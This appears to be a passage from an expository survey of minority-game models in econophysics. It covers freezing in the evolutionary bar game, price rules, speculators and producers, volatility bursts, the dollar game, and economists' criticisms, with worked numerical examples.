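A simple estimate shows when the frozen state can last. If the surviving gene values are spread evenly between ½ and 1, their mean is ¾. When the resource is scarce, the predictor is always "stay", but about N/4 agents still go on average. They keep the bar overcrowded if C is below about N/4. When the resource is plentiful, the predictor is always "go" and about 3N/4 agents go. The bar then always has room if C is above about 3N/4.

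This agrees well with the 75% in the simulations. The estimate is slightly too simple, because agents with gene values just above one half gain so slowly that many reach the threshold by bad luck and draw again. Allowing for this raises the mean gene value to about 0.78 and moves the two thresholds to about 22% and 78%.

The fixed-table game has thresholds at the same fractions, but for a different reason. In that game, a quarter of the agents go to the overcrowded bar every time, whereas in the evolutionary game almost every agent goes occasionally, and the average agent goes about one round in four.

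### Mutation steps and starting values

If agents change their gene values in small steps, those that start below one half stop soon after passing it. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo (2000), in *Dynamical quenching and annealing in self-organization multiagent models*, found a peak just above one half whose width depended only on the mutation step. The frozen crowd therefore has a lower mean gene value than it would if agents drew from the whole range. When the resource is scarce, more agents keep going to the overcrowded bar, so the crowd can freeze at a capacity closer to one half. Burgos and colleagues also found in their thermal treatment of the game that small steps allowed freezing where large ones prevented it.

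However, *Quenching and Annealing in the Minority Game* (Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo) reports a threshold of 77% for 101 agents, slightly further from one half than the 75% for 1,001 agents with large steps. The difference is probably due to crowd size. Attendance in a crowd of 101 varies by four or five from round to round, so overcrowded rounds become rare only when the bar has some spare room.

The starting gene values can also determine whether a crowd freezes. Burgos and colleagues used a version in which the gene value was an agent's probability of going. There was room for 75 of the 101 agents, just below the threshold of about 78 for gene values that start evenly spread.

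- If every agent started at 0.4, they all moved upwards and then stopped, leaving seats empty.
- If they all started at 0.7, they were already winning often enough and had no reason to change.
- If they all started at 0.9, the bar was overcrowded. The agents kept adapting, split into frequent and rare visitors, and filled the bar to capacity.

Burgos and colleagues therefore prefer the word "quenching" to "freezing". In physics, quenching means cooling something so fast that it keeps a disordered structure instead of settling into an orderly one.

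### Twenty places for 101 agents

Suppose 101 agents share a bar with room for 20. If they draw new gene values from the whole range, the frozen state is barely stable, because about 23 agents would go on average and attendance would often fall to 20 or below by chance.

With the mutation step of 0.1 from the 1999 game, the crowd freezes more firmly. By a rough calculation, the agents that start below one half end up averaging about 0.57, and those that start above it about 0.75. The overall mean is about 0.66, so roughly 34 agents go each round and 67 stay at home. Attendance would fall to 20 only once in several hundred rounds. Burgos and colleagues simulated the mirror image, a bar with room for 80, and their simulations also ended in a frozen state.

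In a typical round, the 34 agents who go to the bar lose a point each and the 67 who stay at home gain one. An agent with a gene value of 0.9 stays at home nine times out of ten and gains 0.8 points per round on average. An agent at 0.55 gains only 0.1, but its score still rises. So nearly all the agents are doing well, even though the bar is overcrowded.

The scoring rule is partly responsible. If exactly 20 agents went, they would win and the other 81 would lose, for a total of -61 points. If one more agent went, the bar would be overcrowded and the total would rise to +59. Slight overuse therefore earns the most points, and the frozen crowd's total of about +33 is fairly good, even though nobody in the frozen state has an enjoyable evening at the bar.

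### Starting adaptation again

The agents stop changing because their scores are high. In their test with room for 85 of 101 agents, Burgos and colleagues periodically reset all the scores to zero. After each of the first 15 or so resets, the agents quickly stopped changing again. But each reset forced a few more agents to change, and attendance slowly rose. After about 40 resets, the agents were adapting continuously and filling the bar to capacity.

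Another remedy is for each agent to keep two scores, one for going and one for staying at home, and to change its gene value when either falls too low. In the bar with room for 20, an agent with a gene value of 0.9 wins 90% of its rounds, so a single score keeps rising. But it loses every time it goes, so its separate score for going soon falls to the threshold. In simulations with evenly spread starting values, Burgos and colleagues found that this rule always prevented freezing and that attendance reached capacity, even though the agents received no new information.

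### Calm and efficient use

In the bar with room for 20, the prediction of overcrowding is almost always right, and nobody in the frozen crowd changes behaviour. Attendance has a standard deviation of about 4.5, slightly less than the 5.0 of a coin-tossing crowd, so an observer who saw only attendance figures might think the crowd had solved its problem.

Burgos and colleagues measure waste as the mean square difference between attendance and capacity. For this crowd, the variance of attendance contributes about 21, while average attendance misses capacity by 14, which adds about 200, so fluctuations account for only a tenth of the waste. Similarly, in the simulations of Johnson and colleagues, fluctuations dropped suddenly above 75%, the point where the agents stopped responding to extra seats.

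Steady behaviour shows that few agents are losing enough to make them change. Judging whether they use a resource well also requires knowing its capacity, which these agents never learn. Johnson and colleagues point out that when the bar always has room, somebody could profit by selling guaranteed seats in advance. The game includes no such seller, but a real market might attract one, who would disrupt the steady behaviour.

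## A market version with prices and traders who may stay out

None of the games so far has a price. If the agents on one side each buy a share and the others each sell one, A is the excess demand (buyers minus sellers). A common rule for the price p is then

log p(t + 1) = log p(t) + A/λ,

where the liquidity constant λ sets how many surplus orders it takes to move the price. With λ = 500, each surplus buyer raises the price by about 0.2%. A simpler rule adds A/λ to the price itself, but a long run of selling could then push the price below zero.

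Five rounds with 101 agents, starting from a price of 100, might go like this:

| Round | Buyers | Sellers | A | A/λ | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 46 | +9 | +0.018 | 101.82 |
| 2 | 48 | 53 | -5 | -0.010 | 100.80 |
| 3 | 52 | 49 | +3 | +0.006 | 101.41 |
| 4 | 45 | 56 | -11 | -0.022 | 99.20 |
| 5 | 54 | 47 | +7 | +0.014 | 100.60 |

The imbalances add up to 3, so the price ends 0.6% higher. Any other order of the same five imbalances would give the same final price.

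### Prices from the basic games

Under this rule, the typical price move in a round is √(N × volatility)/λ. For 101 agents and λ = 500, the typical move is 2.0% if everyone tosses a coin and 1.4% in the evolutionary game. In the 1997 game, it is 5.8% with a memory of two rounds and about 0.7% near the best memory length.

The evolutionary game therefore gives a calmer market than coin-tossing does, but not a realistic one. Real price series share several statistical regularities, which economists call stylized facts. The two that matter most here are fat tails, meaning that very large moves are much more common than under a normal distribution, and volatility clustering, meaning that large moves come in bursts that can last for days or months.

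Lo and colleagues found that attendance in the evolutionary game is approximately normal, as expected when many agents make independent random choices. Under a normal distribution, a move of five standard deviations is about 20,000 times rarer than a move of two and a half. With 101 agents, a five-deviation move is an imbalance of about 36 and should happen once in 1.7 million rounds. In real markets, doubling the size of a large move makes it only about eight times rarer.

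The evolutionary game probably would not produce realistic bursts either. Once the gene values have settled into their U shape, the spread of A changes little from round to round. The swings in the mean gene value that Nakar and Hod found make some rounds more lopsided than others, but they follow a fairly regular cycle, whereas real bursts have no typical length.

The 1997 game has a similar problem. When its agents have short memories, large moves come at fairly regular intervals, and when they have long ones, they behave almost like independent coin-tossers. In both games everyone trades one share in every round, so trading volume never changes. Zhu and Meng credit the minority game with capturing fat tails and volatility clustering, but this is true of later versions, in which agents aren't limited to buying or selling one share each round.

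### A price series from a modified evolutionary game

The unmodified 1999 rules do not seem to have produced a published price series. The closest is a modified game in *Coupled effects of market impact and asymmetric sensitivity in financial markets* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2012), with 101 agents, a memory of three rounds and a threshold of -4. But each agent owns at most one share, so it can sell only if it has one and buy only if it has none, and otherwise it waits. An agent's score is its profit or loss from buying a share and later selling it.

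The result depends on the price at which trades take place. If all orders go through at the old price, the agents in the majority win, since they buy before their own orders push the price up. If all orders go through at the new price, the minority wins. Zhong and colleagues used a weighted average of the two prices, with weight β on the new price.

In the model, the price moves by the square root of the imbalance, so if all 101 agents buy, it rises by about 10 points. Suppose they all buy and then all sell. With β = 0.2, they buy at 2 points above the original price and sell at 8 above, gaining 6. With β = 0.8, they buy at 8 above and sell at 2 above, losing 6. They break even at β = 0.5.

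Above that value, the gene values segregated as in the original game, and price changes had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Below it, agents tended to act alike, and the standard deviation was about 5 points. The squared price change equals the size of the imbalance, so these figures correspond to average imbalances of about 3 and 25 agents.

Zhong and colleagues also made losses count more than gains, up to 11 times as much in some runs. When β was high, this flattened the U shape into an even spread, much as a low prize did in Hod and Nakar's simulations with reflecting boundaries, and it hardly affected the price. So segregation goes with small price moves in this version too. They did not test their series for fat tails or bursts. The square-root rule would make fat tails harder to produce, because an imbalance four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

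### Waiting for a good enough strategy

Real traders often watch a market without trading in it. In *Trader dynamics in a model market*, Johnson, Hart and colleagues gave the agents of the 1997 game a minimum confidence level below which they would not trade. This rule could produce large swings in volume and price.

Jefferies, Hart and colleagues (2000), in *From market games to real-world markets*, built a fuller market model on the same idea. Each agent has a few fixed tables and scores each one over the last T rounds, adding 1 for every correct prediction and subtracting 1 for every wrong one. The agent trades only if its best table scores above some minimum. Otherwise it sits out the round but keeps scoring its tables.

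A rough calculation shows how strongly the minimum affects participation. Suppose 101 agents have two tables each, T = 50, and the scores behave like the results of 50 coin tosses. In a typical round, about 100 agents trade with a minimum of -10, about 70 with a minimum of 0, and only about 12 with a minimum of 10. Jefferies and colleagues note that this is a coarse approximation, because the scores of different tables often move together. In the simulations, intermediate minimums could produce spells with almost no trading, followed by a rush into the market.

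In a further version, each agent sets its own minimum score according to its recent success. The minimum is never below zero, so no agent uses a table that has been wrong more often than right. An agent that has lost six more rounds than it has won needs a table with a score of about 6 or more before it trades again.

Agents in the full model also have money and shares, and they trade larger amounts when they are more confident. If an agent's best score exceeds its minimum by 10 and T is 50, it spends a fifth of its cash or sells a fifth of its shares.

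Jefferies and colleagues first tried setting the price by an auction that matched supply and demand exactly in every round. This was unstable because the price fell to zero when there were no buyers and became infinite when there were no sellers. They replaced the auction with the logarithmic price rule and a market-maker, a dealer who fills unmatched orders. When the market-maker accumulated shares, he lowered the price to attract buyers. The agents soon learned to take his money by buying together, waiting and then selling together, so he also had to charge a spread, a gap between his buying and selling prices.

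With these changes, the simulated prices had fat tails and bursts of volatility, and busy periods of trading tended to persist. Jefferies and colleagues present statistics from a single run with a memory of three rounds, two tables per agent and T = 20. In that run, 101 agents tried to buy low and sell high, and another 50 followed trends. The researchers also report that some of these patterns appeared over very large ranges of the parameters. But because the model makes so many changes at once, it is hard to tell which of them produced the realistic prices.

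### Producers and speculators

*Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, uses a much simpler model with two kinds of trader. Producers use the market for their ordinary business, as a firm does when it buys foreign currency to pay a supplier. Speculators trade only to profit from price movements, and they can choose not to trade.

In each round, all the traders receive the same item of news, drawn at random from P possible items. A producer has one fixed table that lists whether to buy or sell after each item, and always trades. A speculator has two such tables and may also choose not to trade.

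A table's score rises by the size of the imbalance when it lists the minority side and falls by the same amount when it lists the majority side. (The next section examines whether traders really profit from being in the minority.) The score for doing nothing rises by a small fixed amount ε per round, like interest on money in the bank. The speculator follows the option with the highest score, so it trades only if one of its tables has been gaining more than ε per round.

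The fixed reward solves a problem with the more obvious rule of trading whenever a table has a positive score. *Minority Games and stylized facts* explains that an agent following that rule loses on every visit to the market. Suppose a table's score rises from -1 to +1 while the agent is watching. The agent then starts to trade, and stops when the score is back at -1. It loses 2 points by trading, but never earned the 2 points the table gained while it was watching. With the fixed reward, a table has to keep earning about ε per round for the agent to stay, so long visits are profitable.

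Producers make prices predictable. With 1,001 producers, each item of news typically leaves about 32 more of them on one side than on the other, and it is the same side every time that item comes up. Speculators can exploit this pattern, and as in the 1997 game, doing so weakens it. When Challet and colleagues added producers to a game in which prices had been unpredictable, predictability rose. When they added more speculators, it fell back to zero. (They measured it by H, as in the theory of the 1997 game.)

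Once there are enough speculators to remove all the predictability, adding more barely changes the average number trading, and the others wait. Without producers, the speculators eventually stop trading because they have nothing to exploit.

Without speculators, the price follows a random walk. With many speculators, it has both of the main stylized facts:

- In a run with 16 news items, 501 speculators, 1,001 producers and ε = 0.01, large price moves came in bursts, at the same times as bursts of trading by speculators. With nearly the same settings, the correlation between the sizes of moves fell slowly with the time between them, as a power law with an exponent of 0.21. The figure for real markets is about 0.3.
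- With 1,001 speculators and 1,200 producers, large price moves followed a power law too, and the tails became fatter when there were more speculators for the same number of producers.

These matches are looser than they look. The exponent for the bursts ranged from 0.09 to 0.6 depending on the settings, and Challet and colleagues chose the settings for the large moves to bring the exponent close to the real one. They fitted a slope of 3.8 and compared it with a real value of about 4, which is the value for the frequency of moves of a given size. But they describe their graph as cumulative, showing the frequency of moves of at least a given size, and the real value for that is about 3.

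When speculators greatly outnumbered producers (9,600 to 320 in one run), the market had repeated "crashes", which were as likely to be sudden rises as sudden falls. After each crash, all the speculators stayed out, leaving the producers' patterns unexploited. The speculators gradually returned, and the number trading levelled off but fluctuated more and more, until many rushed in at once and caused the next crash.

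All of this depends on speculators ignoring their self-impact. When Challet and colleagues made speculators account for it, even approximately, each one ended up either using one table forever or never trading, and the fat tails and bursts disappeared. Fixed-table agents in the 1997 game settled down in the same way. It seems plausible that small investors ignore their effect on prices, but large funds try hard to limit theirs, and the model's traders are all the same size.

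### Why calm and violent markets are so close together

In *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model of stock market* (2003), Challet and Marsili explained why removing predictable patterns can lead to violent price moves. They used an even simpler version of the model, in which each speculator has one table and decides only whether to use it.

When there are few speculators, nearly all the price movement comes from producers reacting to the news. As more speculators arrive and exploit predictable price movements, both predictability and volatility fall. When there are as many producers as news items, predictability nearly vanishes at about 4.15 speculators per news item. Beyond that point, if ε is positive, most additional speculators stay out and volatility levels off. If ε is negative, speculators are willing to trade at a small loss, so they keep entering and volatility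 rises again. The market's behavior therefore changes abruptly at ε = 0.

Near this boundary, a speculator has little reason either to trade or to stay out. Its score changes in every round, partly because of how good its table is and partly by luck. The luck is correlated across speculators because the same imbalance affects all their scores. A large imbalance gives points to everyone whose table listed the minority side and takes them from everyone else, so many speculators may enter or leave the market together. This can cause another large imbalance, which changes the scores again.

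If some tables are clearly profitable or clearly unprofitable, their scores move steadily in one direction, and one large imbalance makes little difference to who trades, so the burst dies out. If this steady movement is weaker than the shared luck, the burst can sustain itself.

Challet and Marsili's simulations fit this explanation. With ε = 0.01 and few speculators, price moves followed a normal distribution. At 20 speculators per news item, the tails followed a power law with a cumulative exponent of 2.8, close to the value of 3 in real markets, and volatility came in bursts. At 200 per item, the bursts disappeared and the exponent was 1.4, so a large move was less than three times as common as one twice its size. These tails were much fatter than those in real markets.

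### The effect of population size

None of these effects appear in the exact theory of this model, which applies to an infinitely large market. Unless ε is exactly zero, price moves follow a normal distribution. Challet and Marsili found the same trend in simulations, where the fat tails disappeared abruptly as they increased the numbers of news items, speculators and producers in proportion.

This happens because the shared part of the luck is relatively weaker in a larger market. When ε is close to zero, bursts begin once the predictable share of the mean squared imbalance falls below roughly 1/√P, where P is the number of news items. That threshold is about a quarter with 16 items but 1% with 10,000, so in the larger market almost all the predictability must disappear before bursts begin.

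The range of ε that allows bursts also shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root of the population, so a market 16 times as large has a range half as wide. Near the edge of this range, a finite market may behave normally in one run and have bursts in another, but a burst never involves only part of the market. Bursts also disappear if speculators respond gradually to their scores instead of switching as soon as one option is ahead.

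Challet and Marsili conclude that real markets operate close to such a boundary. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues had already proposed measuring how close a market is to it by how long the market's price movements take to start looking like a random walk.

But the model only partly explains why a market should be near the boundary. According to *Economics*, a 2005 review, the game organises itself around the critical point once players can enter and leave. This holds for predictability, which speculators drive down to nearly zero whenever there are enough of them, but not for ε, which the modeller sets. Challet and Marsili leave open why real markets should settle close to the part of the boundary that gives the right exponent.

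A small ε is plausible, since a day's interest is tiny compared with a typical day's move in a share price. But the range of ε that allows bursts shrinks as the number of traders grows, and real markets can have very many traders. The explanation would be more convincing if the effective number of independent traders were small, for instance because a few large funds do most of the trading or because many traders use the same methods, but the model includes neither feature.

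### How long the bursts last

*On a universal mechanism for long ranged volatility correlations*, by Bouchaud, Giardina and Mézard, focuses instead on when agents switch between trading and staying out. An agent again compares the scores for the two options and switches when one overtakes the other. If prices are nearly unpredictable, no strategy does well for long, so the difference between the scores is close to a random walk, and the agent switches whenever the walk returns to zero.

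Random walks have no typical return time. If the difference changes by one point per round, up or down with equal probability, about 8% of stays in or out of the market last more than 100 rounds, and about 0.8% last more than 10,000. The share falls with the square root of the duration, as it does for the lifespans of extreme agents in the evolutionary game, a few of which survive for a very long time. Trading activity therefore varies over both short and very long periods, although nothing in the agents' rules refers to weeks or years. These periods have an upper limit because a strategy becomes less profitable when many agents use it, which pulls its score back.

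This predicts that the squared difference in trading activity between two days, averaged over all pairs of days equally far apart, grows as the square root of the time between them, then levels off. If activity had a single typical time scale, the growth would at first be proportional to the time itself.

Bouchaud and colleagues found the square-root pattern in a minority game with 501 agents, each with two tables and the option of staying out. They also found it in the daily number of trades in S&P 500 futures from 1985 to 1998, for gaps of up to about 50 days. The volatility of 17 stock indices gave a similar curve. To compare the game with the data, they rescaled both axes and added a constant for trades with no strategic motive, so the two agree only in the shape of the curve.

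Random switching explains the length of bursts better than their size. Suppose 10,000 agents switch independently and each trades half the time. The number trading would then vary by only about 50 around an average of 5,000, or 1%, however slowly it changed. Large bursts require many agents to switch together. Bouchaud and colleagues allow for this, since their square-root law also holds if all the agents compare shares with bonds in the same way, but we can't tell from the law whether they do. Agents could become synchronised through the shared luck that Challet and Marsili describe, so the two accounts complement each other fairly well.

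Both accounts require agents who can stay out of the market. Yeung and Zhang consider this kind of change crucial for producing stylized facts in minority games, although they also include versions in which agents vary how much they invest.

### Other models that fit as well

The main objection is that many other models produce the same stylized facts. For example, Bouchaud and colleagues also compared the stock index data with a multifractal model, which describes volatility statistically, without any traders. Its curve was almost indistinguishable from that of the minority game. They also raise the possibility that people plan by the day, week, month, quarter and year, and that a mixture of these rhythms could easily look like a power law.

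In a rival model by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, agents switch between following trends and comparing the price with what they think the share is worth, and the model's volatility comes in long bursts. *Evolution and anti-evolution in a minimal stock market model* presents another rival, a market in which new random agents replace some of the old ones. It also produced fat tails and bursts of volatility, with only a few parameters. When selection strongly favoured agents that did well, the correlations in the price series disappeared, so evolution made that market less realistic.

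Youssefmir and Huberman's *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* models computer programs, rather than traders, that compete for two shared resources with out-of-date information about how busy each one is. The programs can switch between strategies that differ, for example, in the age of the information they use. Many mixtures of strategies keep the system stable, and the population drifts randomly among them. Occasionally it drifts into an unstable mixture, which causes a burst of activity before the system settles down again.

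This resembles the explanation by Bouchaud and colleagues, but with one important difference. Youssefmir and Huberman saw bursts with 5,000 agents and argued that these were not ordinary random fluctuations, which shrink as the number of agents grows. In Challet and Marsili's model, however, bursts disappear in large populations. Two models can therefore reproduce the same stylized facts but give different predictions for a market with ten times as many traders.

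A lack of fat tails or bursts is a good reason to reject a model of prices, and the basic minority games fail this test. Producing them is much weaker evidence for a model, particularly when the modeller can adjust the settings until the exponent is right. A better test would use quantities for which the models' predictions differ. In the model with producers and speculators, for example, speculators should be almost absent just after a crash, and their numbers should fluctuate more and more before the next one. Checking this would require data on who is trading, because prices alone do not distinguish speculators from producers.

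### Criticism from economists

Some economists had broader complaints about econophysics, which applies physicists' methods to economics. Most of these models belong to that field. Gallegati, Keen and colleagues (2006), in *Worrying trends in econophysics*, credited it with important empirical contributions, mainly in finance and industrial economics, where well-defined data are plentiful. But they thought physicists knew too little of the existing economics literature and were not careful enough with statistics. Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, describes himself and his three co-authors on the 2006 paper as sympathetic to the field. He found that the same weaknesses were still obstacles and that econophysics still had little influence on economists or policy makers.

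The point about statistics applies to several of the results above, which rest on straight lines on logarithmic graphs, single runs or rescaled curves. Such evidence can show that a model is worth pursuing, but it does not measure how well the model fits compared with its rivals. The critics were not objecting to agent-based models in general, since one of them, Lux, had developed a rival model of switching traders.

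The physicists' reply, *Response to Worrying Trends in Econophysics*, accepts much of the criticism but disagrees with some of it and with part of the proposed remedy. Challet and colleagues had been fairly modest about their own model from the start, writing that it might not be the only route to understanding fat tails, bursts and crashes, but that it was worth investigating. That is a reasonable defence of the model as a possible explanation, but it leaves open whether the model is right for any actual market.

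## The dollar game: whether traders profit from being in the minority

In the model with producers, speculators score a strategy by whether it put them in the minority, not whether it made money. Jefferies and Johnson, in *Designing agent-based market models*, show that traders can keep winning by this measure and still lose money. Suppose a minority of traders keeps buying while the rest sell and the price falls. The buyers win every round, but the shares they accumulate keep losing value, and they end up much poorer when they try to sell them.

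Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, consider this the fundamental misconception behind minority games as market models. A buyer profits if the price rises after the purchase, which depends on what traders do next. If a(t) is an agent's own choice in round t (+1 to buy, -1 to sell), the usual payoff and the one they propose are

minority payoff = -a(t)A(t)

dollar payoff = a(t - 1)A(t).

The dollar payoff multiplies the agent's previous order by the present imbalance. Under the usual price rule, it is proportional to the percentage gain or loss on that order one round later. (A majority game, in which the more crowded side wins, has the payoff a(t)A(t).)

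### One purchase under both payoffs

Suppose the price is 100, the liquidity constant λ is 500, and orders go through at the new price. A trader buys a share in round 1, holds it in round 2 and sells it in round 3.

| Round | Trader | A | New price | Minority payoff | Dollar payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys | +9 | 101.82 | -9 | none yet |
| 2 | Holds | +5 | 102.84 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | Sells | -3 | 102.22 | -3 | 0 |

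The trader makes a profit of about 0.4, or 0.4% of the purchase price. Under the minority payoff, both trades were mistakes because each was on the crowded side. Under the dollar payoff, the purchase was a success, but its 5 points overstate the gain because the price fell partway back before the trader sold. The real gain is 5 - 3 = 2 units of imbalance.

The imbalance of 9 in round 1 does not appear in this sum. It raised the price the trader paid, but the profit depends only on how the price moved afterwards. Jefferies and Johnson give an example in which being in the minority is profitable. A trader sees a price of 10, buys at 9 because most others are selling, and sells at 10 for a profit of 1. Another buys at 11 along with the majority, sells at 10 and loses 1. The minority trade makes a profit because the price returns to 10 after the trader buys.

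### Runaway prices

Andersen and Sornette first compared points with wealth in an ordinary minority game with 501 agents. The agent with the most points consistently did badly financially, while the agent with the fewest did relatively well.

They then gave agents with fixed tables the dollar payoff and let them buy or sell another share in every round. The price went to zero or infinity within tens or hundreds of rounds, regardless of the number of agents, tables or remembered rounds. If most agents buy for a few rounds, the price rises, the tables that recommended buying gain points, and the agents keep buying. In a minority game, the same tables would lose points. Andersen and Sornette call agents who keep buying in this way a "stubborn majority" and compare their behavior to the speculation before the crash of 1929 and during the dot-com boom.

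The stubborn majority's profits may exist only on paper. If 101 agents each buy one share per round for ten rounds, with a starting price of 100 and λ = 500, the price rises to about 754 and each agent's shares are worth about 3,960 more than they cost. If the agents then sell one share each per round, they push the price back to 100 and lose about 650 each. They can make an actual profit if a market-maker adjusts the price according to his own stock of shares, as in the market model of Jefferies and colleagues.

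Since real traders have limited money, Andersen and Sornette also tried a version in which each agent could hold only one position at a time, either owning a share or owing one. An agent then affected excess demand only when it switched positions, so a majority could no longer push up the price by repeating its orders. The prices had fat tails and bursts of volatility. With 101 agents and five tables each, the agents as a group always beat the market-maker if they remembered one round, and always lost if they remembered 11. Andersen and Sornette suggest that agents with long memories react too differently from one another to cooperate.

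They also dismiss the minority game's realistic price statistics as proof of its relevance, but the dollar game's statistics prove no more.

### Expectations about the next price

Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, had already proposed a way to reconcile the two views. A trader placing an order doesn't know the next imbalance and has to rely on an expectation. In the version in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, each trader expects the next price change to be -ψ times the last one. After a rise from 100 to 102, a trader with ψ = 0.5 expects a fall to 101, and a trader with ψ = -0.5 expects a rise to 103.

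Replacing the unknown next imbalance with this expectation makes the dollar payoff roughly proportional to -ψa(t)A(t). Traders who expect prices to revert (positive ψ) therefore receive the minority game's payoff, and those who expect trends to continue (negative ψ) receive the majority game's.

Marsili found that expectations are self-fulfilling in both games. Contrarians bet against the last price move and make reversals more likely, while trend followers prolong trends. Ferreira and Marsili confirmed the difference in simulations in *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*. Minority players with short memories produced imbalances that tended to change sign from one round to the next. Majority players and players using the dollar payoff produced imbalances that tended to keep the same sign. Nearly all the dollar players also stopped switching between tables, as majority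 players do.

A market can contain both trend followers and contrarians. In *Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets*, Challet and Galla analysed a simple mixture in which agents see no history and learn only from the running total of past imbalances. If 70% of the agents are trend followers and 30% are contrarians, all the trend followers end up on one side and all the contrarians on the other. Challet and Galla describe the two groups as equally happy.

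But if the trend followers are the buyers, the price rises in every round, the reversal the contrarians expect never comes, and they lose money on everything they sell. Their strategy looks successful only because the score rewards them for being outnumbered. Marsili's argument therefore explains why a trader might try to be in the minority, but whether the trader profits depends on whether that expectation is right.

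Real traders would presumably notice and change their minds. In *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians*, agents follow trends while price moves are small and turn contrarian when the moves become large, so trends grow for a while and then reverse.

Minority behaviour can also appear without a minority payoff. *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* starts from a delayed majority game, which is uninteresting by itself. When agents had different price expectations and could refuse trades that conflicted with those expectations, the game behaved like a minority game for a reasonable range of settings, provided the agents' memories were longer than six rounds.

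### When traders have to close their positions

Players of the dollar game judge a purchase as if they had sold the share one round later, but they don't have to sell it. Ferreira and Marsili tested what happens when they have to. They split the agents into two equal groups that made new decisions in alternate rounds, and every agent had to reverse its trade in the next round.

Dollar players then behaved much like minority players. They kept switching tables, and volatility was lowest at an intermediate ratio of histories to agents, as in the 1997 game. But majority players still settled on one table.

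A trader who buys in one round and sells in the next gains in proportion to the excess of buyers over sellers in the second round. The minority game gives the same payoff for the sale, since it rewards selling when most others are buying. When positions last only one round, the dollar payoff for opening a position therefore equals the minority payoff for closing it.

However, the reversals are partly built into the rules. Even if the agents chose each new trade by coin toss, having to undo it would give successive imbalances a correlation of -0.5. The experiment shows that very short round trips create a minority game, but it doesn't show that real traders make them.

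Challet and Galla allowed a position to last any number of rounds and divided the profit into three parts. The trader plays a minority game when opening and closing the position, because trading against the crowd gives a better price than the one quoted when the trader decided to trade. In between, the trader places no orders but profits when other people's orders are in the same direction as the position, as in a majority game. In the three-round example, the quoted price rose by 14 units between the two decisions, and the trader lost 9 units on entry and 3 on exit, leaving a profit of 2. Entry and exit usually matter less the longer the trader holds the position.

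A trader can even profit by being in the majority both when buying and when selling. In *The demise of constant price impact functions and single-time step models of speculation*, Challet considers a speculator who knows that a large order is coming. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the price is 100, each share bought raises it by 1, each share sold lowers it by 1, and the large order is to buy 10 shares. The speculator first buys 5 shares at 105. The large order raises the price to 115, and the speculator then sells the 5 shares at 110, for a profit of 25. Nobody else trades in the two rounds when the speculator does, so the speculator is in the majority both times.

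The large order still moves the price by 10, but the price now also moves by 5 before the order and by 5 after it. Unlike speculators in the minority game, this speculator exploits a predictable pattern without removing it, and makes the price more volatile.

### Holding a share between patterns

Challet's *Inter-pattern speculation* presents a model in which traders have a reason to open a position, hold it and close it. They act only when they recognise a pattern, such as a piece of news or a short-term average price crossing a long-term one. In the simplest version, each trader knows two patterns, drawn at random from a larger set, and tracks the average price change between one and the other. If the change exceeds a minimum per round, the trader buys (or sells short, if the price usually falls) at the first pattern and holds the position until the second appears.

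With no minimum, 1,000 such traders produced the beginning of a bubble. The price rose or fell until everyone had taken the same position, and then the price stayed constant because nobody wanted to close their position. With a positive minimum, the bubble eventually ended, and the price returned to its starting level and fluctuated for a while before all the traders withdrew. Traders who misjudged their effect on the price took longer to learn that there was nothing to exploit, because they mistook the fluctuations they had caused for opportunities.

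Challet then added producers, whose orders depended on the current pattern. Speculators could profit from the producers only if some patterns were more likely than others to follow a given pattern. As the number of speculators grew, price changes became less predictable and less volatile, and the speculators went from making money to losing it. With five patterns, and so ten possible pairs, they began to lose money at about ten speculators.

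This resembles the minority game with producers, although the speculators could remove only part of the predictability. Challet therefore proposes a different interpretation of the minority game, in which traders choose whether to exploit an opportunity and A measures whether too many or too few do. Traders then have good reason to want to be in the minority, because an opportunity is worth most when few others use it.

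This defence is convincing, but if A is no longer the excess demand, it cannot be put into the price rule. Challet accepts that the game is then not an explicit model of price changes, though he expects bursts in A to correspond to bursts in trading volume. The price series calculated from minority games in the previous section would need a separate justification.

Holding positions also changes the role of history. *Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility of financial stylized facts* (2019) describes a model of round-trip trading in which the history has to come from actual price changes, because players use it to look for profitable opportunities. The model could not use Cavagna's random histories, which left volatility almost unchanged in the 1997 game.

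### Agents compared with their own strategies

The payoff also determines whether agents gain by switching to the strategy with the best record. Satinover and Sornette (2007), in *"Illusion of Control" in Minority and Parrondo Games*, compared agents' actual points in the minority game with the average points their tables would have earned on paper. They extended the comparison to majority and dollar games in *Illusory versus Genuine Control in Agent-Based Games* (2008). In one example, 31 agents had a memory of two rounds and two tables each, and chose between their tables according to the last round only:

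| Payoff | Agents' points per round | Their tables' average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | -0.21 | -0.06 |
| Majority | +0.43 | +0.08 |
| Dollar | +0.39 | +0.06 |

Switching tables hurts agents in the minority game because they crowd onto the same successful ones. In the other two games, a table becomes more successful when many agents adopt it.

To test this explanation, Satinover and Sornette made three of the 31 agents always use the table with the worst record. In the minority game, these three did better than the others when memories were shorter than four rounds, but not with longer memories. In the majority and dollar games, they did worse than the others at every memory length tried.

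Some of the gap in the minority game arises because the scores of unused tables ignore self-impact. Satinover and Sornette reply that agents who actually played a single fixed table also did better than agents who switched. Switching therefore does some harm, but the advantage in their mixed groups was only about 0.002 points per round, compared with a gap of 0.15 in the example. In a crowd of 31 coin-tossers, self-impact lowers each agent's score by about 0.14 points per round, so it may account for much of the gap.

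However, agents with memories at or above the critical length do better than the average of their tables if they keep their scores from the beginning and the game runs until it settles. Satinover and Sornette consider this unrealistic for markets, since 31 agents with a memory of ten rounds would need more than 200,000 rounds to settle.

They describe the agents' control over their results as illusory in the minority game and genuine in the dollar game, but it is genuine only in a narrow sense. The agents in the dollar game gain 0.39 points per round on average, and they cannot all be making money from one another. Either the market-maker is paying them or the gains may disappear when they try to sell, as with the stubborn majority.

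### When the minority payoff is defensible

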